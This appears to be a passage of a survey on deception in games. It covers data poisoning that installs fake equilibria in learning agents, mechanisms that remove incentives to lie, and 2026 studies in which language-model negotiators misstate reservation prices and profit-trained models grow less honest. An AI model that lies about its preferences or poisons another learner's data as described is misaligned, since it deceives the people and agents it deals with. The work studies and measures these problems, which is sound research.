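Wu and colleagues designed the linear program described earlier, which makes a policy dominant, for this setting. They showed that attacking each agent separately is wasteful. In one of their examples, the first action earns a player 3 or 1, depending on the other player's action, while the second earns 2 or 0, respectively. The first action is already dominant for both players, so the attacker doesn't need to change any rewards to make them choose it. A method that ignores the other player's action compares 3 or 1 with 2 or 0 without matching the cases, and may change rewards unnecessarily.

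However, making an action dominant requires records of every joint action in every state, and the attacker may have to edit most of them. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, ask for less. In a two-player zero-sum game, they only make the target the unique Nash equilibrium. Let R†(i, j) be the average edited reward of the row player for the joint action (i, j), and let (i\*, j\*) be the target. The attacker solves

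minimise the sum of |edited reward − original reward| over all records
subject to R†(i, j\*) + ι ≤ R†(i\*, j\*) ≤ R†(i\*, j) − ι for all i ≠ i\* and j ≠ j\*,

with every edited reward inside the permitted range. The constraints mean that each player would lose at least ι by departing from the target alone. They involve only the target's row and column, so the other records don't matter.

For example, suppose two agents learn rock-paper-scissors from five records, and the attacker wants both to play rock. The numbers are the row player's rewards, and ι is 0.01:

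| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1, edited to 0.01 | 1 |
| Paper | 1, edited to −0.01 | no record | no record |
| Scissors | −1 | no record | no record |

The two edits add up to 2.02. The agents now believe that paper loses slightly to rock, so each of them always plays rock. Anyone who knows the real rules can beat them by playing paper.

In tests on matching pennies with 100 records for each joint action, the total change was 99 on average, compared with 198 for making the target dominant. With one record for each, the totals were 1.06 and 2.06. More data requires a larger total change because the attacker has to shift an average over more records. The method extends to Markov games by imposing the same constraints in every state and at every step, and remains a linear program. It also works on learners that allow for some error in their estimates, as long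 as the margin of error is small enough.

This method can't fake an equilibrium in which the players randomise, because the probabilities in such an equilibrium change with the slightest change in the payoffs, and agents that learn from limited data consider many slightly different games possible. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by changing the exact payoff table that the players receive. The designer can then install any randomised equilibrium in which both players use the same number of actions, and choose how much each player earns on average. A malicious designer might prefer a randomised equilibrium because players could become suspicious if a game suddenly had an obvious best action. A well-meaning designer could use the same method to make an unfair game fair. If the new payoffs really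 apply, the designer has changed the players' incentives without deceiving them.

### How well can offline learners protect themselves?

Defences against poisoned data usually assume that the attacker can edit at most a fraction ε of the records. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) prove a lower limit on any learner's error under this assumption and give algorithms whose error comes close to that limit.

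Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study agents that learn from people's preferences between recorded runs instead of from numerical rewards, when a fraction ε of the records is corrupted. They measure error by how far the learned policies are from a Nash equilibrium. If the data cover all the relevant policies well, the error is roughly proportional to ε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and single-player departures from it, their bound is proportional to √ε. With 1% of the records corrupted, and ignoring constants, these values are 0.01 and 0.1. The methods for both cases take an impractical amount of computation, so the paper also considers a weaker kind of equilibrium that is easier to compute.

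A limit on the fraction of edited records is not always realistic. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the attacker edited two of the five records, and no learner could be expected to recover the real rules from the other three.

Some learning problems are hard to poison even if the learner takes no precautions. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which an attacker with a limited budget can make a single agent learn a chosen policy, in problems where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. Linearity can protect a learner. For example, suppose a shopkeeper assumes that profit rises or falls in a straight line with the height of a lamp. No sales figures from an attacker can convince the shopkeeper that medium lamps are more profitable than both short and tall ones. But the same assumption would prevent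 the shopkeeper from learning this if it were true.

### Poisoning compared with lying

An inception attack can also bring about the outcome in the lamp market. If trader 2 convinces trader 1 that it will bring 1 whatever happens, trader 1 brings 0.5, and trader 2's best reply is to bring 0.75. The methods differ in the access they need and in the false belief they create:

| Method | What the deceiver or attacker needs | What trader 1 wrongly believes |
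|---|---|---|
| Stating a fake reward function | Trader 1's trust | Trader 2 will bring 1 |
| Moving in step | A clue to trader 1's experiment before trader 2 chooses | Bringing more than 0.5 wouldn't pay |
| Falsifying profits | Control over the profits that trader 1 sees | Bringing more than 0.5 wouldn't pay |

Trader 1 could discover the lie on the first day by counting the lamps on trader 2's stall. With the other two methods, trader 1 keeps seeing evidence that supports its mistaken belief.

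Poisoning can also produce behaviour that a lie about the deceiver's rewards cannot. McMahan and colleagues point out that an attacker must change both players' rewards to induce arbitrary behaviour in the victim, and an inception attack changes only the deceiver's. In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim that knows its own payoffs will defect regardless of what it believes about its partner, so no lie about the partner's rewards can make it cooperate. However, an attacker that edits the victim's records can make cooperation look dominant.

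## Can rules be designed so that lying about rewards does not pay?

The shopkeeper uses whatever it learns to get the best deal for itself, so a lamp buyer can gain by pretending to have a better offer elsewhere. The shopkeeper could instead commit in advance to a rule for responding to every possible report. The rule is *incentive compatible* if a buyer does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. It is *strategyproof* if this holds no matter what anyone else reports.

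The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Buyers submit sealed bids for a lamp, and the highest bidder gets it but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the lamp is worth 8 to one of the buyers:

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 6 | Gain from bidding 8 | Gain from bidding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
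| 9 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The honest bid of 8 is never worse than any other bid. If the buyer bids less, it can miss the chance to buy the lamp for under 8, and if it bids more, it can end up paying over 8. The buyer's own bid determines whether it wins, but only the rival's bid determines the price. If winners paid their own bids, a buyer that expected a rival bid of 5 would bid just over 5 instead of 8.

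Honest bidding is safe only if the shopkeeper keeps its promise. If the rival bids 5, the shopkeeper learns that the winner would have paid 8 but can charge only 5. If it could add a fake bid of 7.99 after opening the envelopes, it could charge the winner 7.99 instead.

### What is possible without payments?

Suppose nine customers vote on which single item a shop should stock. Four want lamps, three want rugs, and two want candles, with rugs as their second choice. If everyone votes honestly, lamps win. If the two who want candles vote for rugs instead, rugs win five to four, and those two get a result they prefer to lamps.

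Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that other voting rules can't avoid this problem. If a rule without randomness can select at least three outcomes, and people may rank them in any order, then either someone can sometimes gain by lying or one person is a dictator whose favourite always wins. Randomising helps only a little, by letting a strategyproof rule draw lots between rules that depend on one person's ranking and rules that only ever choose between two fixed outcomes.

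Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, proved a similar limit for rules that produce a whole ranking instead of a single winner. With four or more options, no such rule can treat everyone equally, respect unanimous agreement, and also prevent people from bringing the result closer to their own ranking by lying.

More rules can remove the incentive to lie if people's preferences have a known structure. Suppose three customers want the shop at 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each prefers temperatures closer to their ideal. If the shop uses the average, 21, the third customer can raise it to 25 by reporting 37. If it uses the median, 20, the third customer can't change the temperature by exaggerating.

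The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out truthful reporting when a leader faces a single follower. The leader can offer a menu and let the follower choose, which makes the follower a dictator in the theorem's sense, which the theorem allows. The difficulty is designing a menu that also gives the leader a good payoff.

### Committing to a response for each type

Suppose 80% of lamp buyers have an outside offer worth 0.2 and the rest have one worth 0.5. If the shopkeeper plays its best commitment against each type it infers, all buyers act as if they had the better offer, and it earns 0.5 from each. It could instead charge the full price 80% of the time, whatever it infers. It would lose the buyers who really have the better offer, but would earn 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on average. If buyers were honest, it could earn 0.74 on average.

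A rule can do better still if it treats types differently without making any of them worth imitating. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from target A, 1 from target B, and nothing if it meets the guard. Against an honest attacker, the defender guards A three-quarters of the time and B a quarter of the time. Either target then gives the attacker ¾ on average. It attacks A, and the defender loses ¼ on average. If the attacker acts as if A were worth only 1, the defender guards each target half the time. The attacker still attacks A, but its average gain rises to 1½ and the defender's average loss rises to ½.

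The remedy uses the fact that an attacker who really valued both targets at 1 would be indifferent between them. The defender announces that it will guard B slightly less often if it infers this type:

| Inferred value of A | Guard on A | Guard on B | Target that this type attacks | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | B | −0.51 |

An impostor now has to attack B to keep up the pretence, which earns it 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it would get by being honest. The rule lowers the defender's payoff by 0.01, and only against attackers who really value the targets equally. Reducing B's protection in this way after every report, as Gan and colleagues suggest, would be a mistake, because an honest attacker who valued A at 3 would then switch to B and the defender would lose 0.76.

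For a finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues compute the rule with the highest *efficiency*. A rule's efficiency is the defender's payoff as a share of what it would earn if the attacker were honest, measured for the type that makes this share lowest. They first shift all payoffs so that none is negative. They don't maximise the defender's lowest payoff because no rule can earn more than the security value against a truly spiteful attacker, so that one type would give many good and bad rules the same score.

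The algorithm tests whether some rule reaches a given share ξ. It takes the types in order, starting with the one that is best for the defender when honest. For each type, it calculates how much protection every target needs so that the defender gets its share and no earlier type gains by imitating this one. A binary search then finds the highest feasible ξ. Under the resulting rule, every type's best choice is to be honest. The computation takes polynomial time in security games, but the same problem is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games.

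If the list of types is infinite or unknown, the defender can use a simpler rule that randomises how it breaks the attacker's ties. An honest attacker doesn't mind which of its best responses the defender induces, but a liar does. The rule doesn't always deter lying. In the example, the liar would have to attack each target half the time and would earn 1, which is still more than ¾.

In random games, a defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. Defending became much more valuable when the games included a spiteful type that every attacker could imitate. In those games, the best rule sometimes let the defender earn nearly as much as it would have against honest attackers, and the simpler rule usually did better than no defence but worse than the best rule.

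*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* studies menus for a leader who knows how likely each type is. It finds that lotteries can raise the leader's payoff. In one example with three equally likely types of poacher, the ranger earns at most ⅓ without a lottery and ⅔ with one. The best incentive-compatible menu is also easier to compute when lotteries are allowed, because it takes only a single linear program.

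All these rules fail if the liar can stop behaving like the type it pretended to be. An attacker who posed as the second type in the table and then attacked A would earn 1½. Gan and colleagues exclude this possibility because the switch would reveal the deception, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who plans only one real attack.

### Learning slowly on purpose

A leader can also make lying unattractive by waiting before it uses what it learns. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a follower with payoffs between 0 and 1 who discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per round. If the leader ignores each response for D rounds, a lie today can't bring the follower any benefit until then. Its total benefit is worth at most

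γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ)

today, so the follower won't give up more than this to mislead the leader. To keep the amount below ε, it is enough to wait for

D = ln(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (1 − γ)

rounds, rounded up. With ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Follower's discount factor γ | Delay in rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 922 |
| 0.999 | 11,513 |

In the lamp shop, a buyer with an outside offer of 0.2 would then stay away only if coming would gain it 0.01 or less. The shopkeeper's search for the highest chance of a full price that the buyer would accept would end within about 0.01 of the true answer, 0.8. Without the delay, the buyer could bring the search's result down to 0.01.

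The leader must still handle small lies and stale information. One simple method runs D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, each using only the feedback from its own rounds, but this can multiply the leader's total loss by D. For several kinds of game, Haghtalab and colleagues found methods that add to the loss instead of multiplying it. In a security game with n targets, the defender's regret over T rounds grows roughly as n(log T + 1/(1 − γ)). For security games and pricing, they also give methods that work when the leader doesn't know γ.

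The leader will be tempted to look at the new information early. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a third party that would remove this temptation by holding the information back. No similar arrangement helps against a very patient follower, because the delay needed grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

### Paying agents to reveal what they want

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, study a principal, an outside party that watches agents play and can pay them for particular actions. The principal tries to find the payments that make the agents indifferent, rather than asking them what they want.

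With one agent, the principal acts as if it were playing a zero-sum game in which it wants the agent's total reward to be as low as possible. Let u list what the agent earns from each action, measured from the average, and let p list the payments. Each payment must be between 0 and 2, and they must average 1. The principal's only equilibrium strategy is

p = 1 − u.

With these payments, the agent gets a total of 1 from each action. Any other permitted payments would give it more than 1 from at least one action, and it would choose that action.

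The principal doesn't need to know u to find these payments. It starts by paying 1 for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent took and raises the others to keep the average at 1. Suppose a lamp is worth 0.8 to a buyer and a rug 0.2. The buyer keeps choosing the lamp until the payments reach 0.7 for a lamp and 1.3 for a rug. The difference between the payments, 0.6, is how much more the buyer values the lamp.

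This takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² for an error of ε, so an answer ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many rounds. The buyer also receives about 1 per round on average, more than a lamp is worth to it. With several agents, the principal studies one at a time and pays the others to take the actions it names. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case cost of learning a game rises with the number of rounds, so the principal can't avoid this increase by choosing small payments carefully.

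The method works on any agent whose regret over T rounds is at most C√T, for some constant C. Zhang and colleagues show that such an agent can still pass off false payoffs as its own if they differ from its true payoffs by at most C/(2√T). This limit is 0.005 if C is 1 and T is 10,000.

An agent that plans around the payments can lie much more. Suppose the buyer acts as if it valued the lamp at 1 and the rug at 0. The payments then settle at 0.5 for the lamp and 1.5 for the rug, and the buyer chooses each item half the time. Its true value plus the payment is 1.3 for a lamp and 1.7 for a rug, which averages to 1.5, the same as an honest buyer gets. Over 10,000 rounds, the buyer loses only about 3 in total by lying, before the payments settle. If the shopkeeper later pays the buyer to take rugs, it will offer 1 per visit instead of 0.6, and the buyer will recover its loss within about eight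 visits.

This buyer breaks the no-regret condition because, at the payments it actually saw, it would have earned 0.2 more per round by always choosing rugs. But that extra reward was never available, since the principal would have cut the payment for rugs if the buyer had kept taking them. An agent that understands this has no reason to keep its regret low. The method therefore reveals the preferences of agents known to run no-regret algorithms, but doesn't give other agents a reason to be honest.

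### Training one policy on several people's reports

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a program estimates a reward function from their choices, and training produces a policy that earns high rewards under it. If the people disagree, each can try to pull the policy towards its own taste. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example that can be pictured as two people rating a chatbot. Ann cares only about how concise its answers are, and Ben only about how friendly they are. The developer chooses the style with the highest total score:

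| | Concise | Friendly | Total if both are honest | Total if Ann lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style a | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Style b | ¾ | 0 | ¾ | ¾ |

Ann lies by choosing as if she disliked friendliness as much as she likes concision. Style b then wins, so her payoff rises from ½ to ¾ and Ben's falls from ½ to 0.

One liar among many can do far more damage by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. If a nearly worthless output has a lot of that feature, the developer may choose it over one that almost everybody values highly. In the paper's example, the group loses nearly all the value it would have received, while the liar gains a tiny amount.

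No strategyproof method can avoid large losses in every case. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k people, such a method sometimes achieves only 1/k of the possible total. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. The shared second choice would give a total of nearly 10, but letting one person, the dictator, decide gives about 1. Choosing the dictator at random, the main example of a truthful rule in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), also gives about 1.

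Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based rule that is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions. It estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature, along with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over all the medians that the margins allow.

The proof assumes that a policy can vary each feature independently. The policy then maximises every feature with a positive median weight and minimises every feature with a negative one, so someone who likes a feature can't do better than report a positive weight. But this assumption rules out the trade-off between concise and friendly answers that caused the problem.

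With the trade-off, a person can still gain by lying. Suppose three people give concision and friendliness weights of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1). The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so style a beats style b by 0.5 to 0.45. The first person prefers style b, which is worth 0.75 to them, while style a is worth 0.7. If they report a friendliness weight of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the median friendliness weight also falls to 0.2, and style b wins by 0.45 to 0.4.

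The median can also misrepresent a group of honest people. Suppose 60 out of 100 people slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 like it a lot, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, but the median is −0.1, so the rule minimises the feature. Adding more people wouldn't help if the proportions stayed the same. The paper's claim that the rule approaches the best policy as the group grows therefore needs a further condition, such as opinions spread symmetrically around the average.

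Even where the theory applies, it requires a lot of data. With k people, d features and n comparisons per person, and ignoring constants, the possible gain from lying shrinks as √(d/n), and the bound on the policy's shortfall is √(d/k) + k√(d/n). With 100 people and ten features, the first term of that bound is about 0.3. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would take ten million comparisons from each person.

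Payments offer another way out. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, charge each group that shares a model for the harm its report does to the others:

payment = the others' best total without this group − the others' total with it.

If Ann is honest, Ben gets ½ with or without her, so she pays nothing. If she lies, Ben loses ½, so she pays ½ and ends up with ¼ instead of ½. The second-price auction uses the same principle. The winner pays 5 because, without the winner, the rival would have gotten a lamp worth 5 to it.

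To calculate the payments exactly, the developer has to train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing models saved during the main run takes almost no extra computation but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but the developer may end up paying some of the groups. All these methods require people to be willing to pay for influence, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider impractical in many settings.

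### Is the truth worth its price?

Honest followers matter to a leader only as a means to a good payoff. In the simulations in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, a leader who naively trusted deceitful followers usually earned nearly as much as one with honest followers. In almost every experiment, the best menus that tolerated lying earned the leader even more than honesty would have. Some lies help both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma where the leader commits first, a follower who pretends to like mutual cooperation can get the leader to cooperate, and then has to cooperate too to keep up the pretence. Deception did more harm when there were many possible types, so a leader has the most reason to give followers an incentive to be honest in those games.

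Sometimes a rule can make buyers honest without making their honesty useful. In the earlier shop where half the buyers are lamp-lovers and half are rug-lovers, suppose the shopkeeper commits to discounting the lamp with probability x for buyers who say "lamps" and x′ for those who say "rugs". Buyers are honest only if x is at least x′. The shopkeeper's average payoff is

½(1 − x) + ½x′,

which can't be more than ½ under that condition. It could earn as much by tossing a coin and asking nothing.

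If the payoffs are in money, the shopkeeper can earn 2 instead of ½ by charging the buyer a fee of 2 and discounting whichever item the buyer names. An honest buyer is left with 5 − 2 = 3, the same as with the coin toss, and a buyer who names the wrong item is left with 1 − 2 = −1.

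## Do language-model agents misstate what they want, and are they believed?

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train programs that negotiated in words over how to divide a set of items. Some programs feigned interest in items that were worthless to them so they could later "concede" those items in exchange for something they wanted.

General-purpose language models can now bargain without special training, and several studies from 2026 examine how they do it. Many concern a *reservation price*, the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. This price determines what a trader earns from any deal, so a trader who misstates it also misstates its reward function.

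In an example from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a seller run by Claude Sonnet 5 had a cost of 22.4, and a buyer run by GPT-5.1 valued the item at 26.6. Neither knew the other's figure. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost and asked for 34, although it had noted in its private reasoning that 25 would earn it 2.6. The buyer then estimated in its own private reasoning that the seller's cost was "somewhat above 25", and raised its offer to 26. The seller rejected this too, in the last message allowed, so both earned nothing.

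The seller made a false statement and the buyer believed it, but the seller gave up a profit of 3.6. A study that measures only false statements, only beliefs or only profits would miss part of what happened. Erdogan and colleagues add that the example doesn't prove that the claim caused the higher offer or that the seller intended to deceive.

### How often do agents mislead?

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured all three. Two copies of the same model bargained for up to six rounds over cheap goods such as rice or soap. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. In the four conditions, both traders, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither knew the other's reservation price. Traders who didn't have the exact price knew the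 range it came from. Five models each played 80 negotiations per condition.

GPT-5.2 then judged the transcripts. Its honesty scale gives 0 for outright lies, 1 for statements that are misleading but technically true, 2 for withholding information, and 4 for openness even against the speaker's own interest. Credulity runs from 0 for ignoring the other side's claims to 4 for trusting them completely. When only the seller knew both prices, the results were:

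| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Seller's share of the gains | Buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

When only the buyer knew both prices, buyers scored between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, and sellers took between 62% and 68% of the gains.

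All five models misled their partners, but the judges disagreed on how often they lied outright. For the Claude models and GPT-5.2, the GPT-5.2 judge gave informed traders an honesty score of 0 in 4–7% of cases, while a second judge, GLM 5.2, gave it in 10–25%. A human who rated 20 transcripts was stricter than any of the AI judges. The GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 judges still ranked 16 experiments by average honesty in almost the same order, and both rated Claude Opus 4.7 the least honest of the five models.

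Some of what the judges penalised may be ordinary haggling. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a reservation price of $1.29 offered its goods at $1.95 and called this a "fair price", which is hardly a factual claim. But a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed its minimum price was about $1 higher than it really was. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) excludes possibly legitimate tactics, such as "preference hardening", from its list of misaligned behaviours in negotiation. The rate of deception a study reports depends heavily on which tactics it counts as deceptive.

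Erdogan and colleagues have since tested ten newer models in similar games, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. They measured outcomes and gave only examples of misleading claims, so their results don't show whether stronger models mislead more or less often.

### Do the listeners believe them?

The credulity scores in the table are slightly above the midpoint of 2, so the buyers seem to have been mildly trusting. When neither side knew the other's price, most scores were below 2. However, the two judges agreed much less about credulity than about honesty, and one judge, GLM 5.2, rated the uninformed buyers played by three of the models slightly below 2. The scores also measure how a trader responds to claims in conversation, and a trader can sound trusting without changing its offers.

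Prices also give some indication of whether buyers believed sellers. A buyer convinced that a seller's costs were higher than they really were should pay more than a buyer who knew the true costs. In these experiments, uninformed buyers paid less. They may still have believed what they heard, since they also started from much lower offers, but any false beliefs raised prices by less than the lower offers reduced them.

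Erdogan and colleagues give two examples of listeners who weren't fooled. In one, GPT-5.1 described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other trader, who knew both sides' values, objected, and they agreed on a more even deal. In the other, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed, but Gemini challenged this and secured the best possible exchange. In both examples, the game's instructions included the warning "Statements are voluntary and unverified", which may have made the listeners more sceptical.

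The buyer who believed the false cost claim had no way to check it. A reservation price is harder to verify than a claim about a proposed deal, which is one reason it is useful to lie about.

### Does misleading the other side pay?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that, with all five models, a trader who knows both reservation prices gets the smaller share of the gains, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. They attribute this to the offers. For example, when a bag of rice is worth $2.60 to the buyer and costs the seller $1.80, a buyer who knows both figures opens at about $1.90 on average. An uninformed buyer, who knows only that the seller's price is between $1.20 and $2.10, typically opens at about $1.38. The uninformed buyer later concedes more but still gets a better price. An informed seller facing an uninformed buyer concedes more than it would if the buyer were informed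 too.

The experiment doesn't compare lying sellers with honest ones, so it can't isolate the gain from lying. In the closest test, the researchers removed the messages and let two copies of GPT-5.2 exchange only prices. Removing the messages moved the average price towards the seller by about 8% of the available gains when only the seller knew both reservation prices, and made no significant difference when only the buyer knew them. Talking, including any lies, therefore didn't help the informed side and sometimes hurt it.

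The effect of free conversation on how agents divide the gains from a deal depends on the model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. Removing free conversation raised the buyer's share of the gains from 41.9% to 51.3% when two copies of GPT-5-mini negotiated, but it raised the seller's share with Google's two stronger models. All the models had the same instructions, so the prompt doesn't explain the difference.

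Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, looked more closely at why information helps so little. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of what mattered to the other side. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition with Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

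In their written reasoning, the agents often identified the other side's priorities early. But a seller given a list of the buyer's priorities tended to concede what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return, so the buyer earned more and the seller less than when neither side had such a list. The final deal depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on what either side valued. Requiring agents to name a demand in return for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient.

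These agents would be poor at the kind of deception McMahan and colleagues describe, in which the deceiver works out how its victim will respond and takes advantage of that response. They might still be easy to deceive. If a seller gives a buyer whatever it seems to want, a buyer that misstates its priorities could get concessions on things it doesn't value and trade them away later, as the 2017 programs did. Cosentino and colleagues did not test this, because they gave their agents only true lists.

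### When knowledge does help

Erdogan and colleagues found that traders could gain a great deal from knowing the other side's reservation price. In their shortest bargaining game, one trader names a price and the other can only accept or refuse. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 68.8% of the gains when they knew only that a profitable price existed, and 97.3% when both sides knew both reservation prices. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's share fell from 27.4% to 0.4% with the same added information.

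Giving exact information only to the seller helped the seller with all ten models when the seller moved first, but made the seller no better off with nine of the ten when the buyer moved first. The ten included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1, which are older than the GPT-5.5 agents that did not profit from their knowledge in the rice game, so the bargaining rules better explain the conflicting results than the strength of the models does. A trader who makes a single final offer can use the other side's reservation price directly, without holding firm for six rounds.

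The outcome also depends on how exactly agents know each other's preferences. In a game where two agents traded resources, GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7% of the possible total gains when they knew only how the other side ranked the resources, and 90.8% when they knew the exact values. In markets that gave the second agent more scope to gain at the first's expense, exact values raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the first's by 22.5. The agents in the car sale had only ranked lists, which may partly explain why they were so accommodating. With Claude Sonnet 5, however, exact values helped both traders.

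An agent should gain most from misleading its opponent about its reservation price when the opponent would gain most from knowing the true one. For example, a buyer would have a strong reason to understate the most it would pay if it faced a GPT-5.1 seller that could make only one offer. The experiments with exact information supplied true values, so they don't show how often such a lie would succeed.

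### What training for profit changes

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible from bargaining. The reward was its share of the gains, or zero if there was no deal, with nothing extra for deception. They trained it separately as a buyer and as a seller, using two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO. The other trader remained untrained and did not know the trained agent's reservation price.

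| Trained agent | Price shift in its favour, as a share of the gains | Change in its honesty | Change in the other side's credulity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 | No significant change |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 | No significant change |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 | +0.46 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 | No significant change |

Honesty fell from about 2 in all four cases. According to both judges, it also fell with more expensive goods that had not appeared in training. These results compare the same model before and after training, so they are better evidence that training causes dishonesty than a comparison between different companies' models would be.

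Training for profit doesn't necessarily make an agent harder to fool. Trained sellers became less trusting, but trained buyers became slightly more trusting when neither side knew the other's price.

It is less clear that the agents profited because they were dishonest. The price moved by similar amounts whether or not the other side became more credulous, which suggests that tougher offers caused much of the change. In one example with a model trained in both roles, the messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before, but the prices were more extreme. The judge also saw the prices, so some of the lower honesty scores may reflect a greater contrast between friendly words and greedy offers.

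Removing the messages had mixed effects. When only the buyer knew both reservation prices, as in its training, the CISPO buyer lost almost all of its advantage over an even split, but the GRPO buyer lost none. When both sides knew both prices, both buyers lost most of their advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that buyer training exploits the text channel. But when both sides knew the reservation prices, neither could be misled about them, so the messages must have helped those buyers in some other way. The CISPO seller still got high prices without messages, but only in 30% of negotiations instead of 76%. Its messages seem to have helped persuade buyers to accept harsh terms, though not necessarily by making them believe something false.

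### Misreporting to a set of rules

An agent can also misstate its preferences to a program that matches people with jobs or school places. The program treats every submitted preference list as true. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. All agents knew the rules and everyone's preferences.

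Whether lying helps an applicant depends on the rules. Suppose Ann prefers company X, then Y, then Z. X prefers Bob to her, but Y prefers her to Carl. Bob applies to X first and Carl to Y. Under the *Boston* mechanism, companies make final decisions in each round, so Ann loses X to Bob, and by then Y has already taken Carl. She would have got Y by listing it first. Under *deferred acceptance*, Y holds Carl's application only provisionally and drops him when Ann applies, so she has no reason to lie.

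The agents mostly responded to this difference. They nearly always reported truthfully under deferred acceptance, but often misreported under the Boston mechanism. Those who misreported there often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under a third mechanism, EADA, which adjusts deferred acceptance to give applicants better places overall, lying can help an applicant, but it is hard to work out how. Agents lied less often under EADA than under the Boston mechanism, and many of their lies left them worse off.

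In the two markets where lying could pay under EADA, the truth-telling rates were:

| Mechanism | Language-model agents | People in an earlier experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | 87% | About 70% |

The agents were more honest than people under both mechanisms. They were more honest under deferred acceptance, the only one of the two that is strategyproof, whereas people were more honest under EADA. Some agents named the mechanism or its dominant strategy unprompted, which suggests that they had learned the textbook answer and that their honesty may depend partly on recognising a well-known mechanism.

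Truth-telling also depended on the model and the wording. Under top trading cycles, a strategyproof mechanism in which applicants in effect exchange their priorities, Gemini's truth-telling rates were mostly between 70% and 90%. GPT-5.2 was usually more truthful under this mechanism than under EADA, while Gemini was less truthful under it. Truth-telling fell by about four percentage points on average when the same market was described as one for jobs instead of schools.

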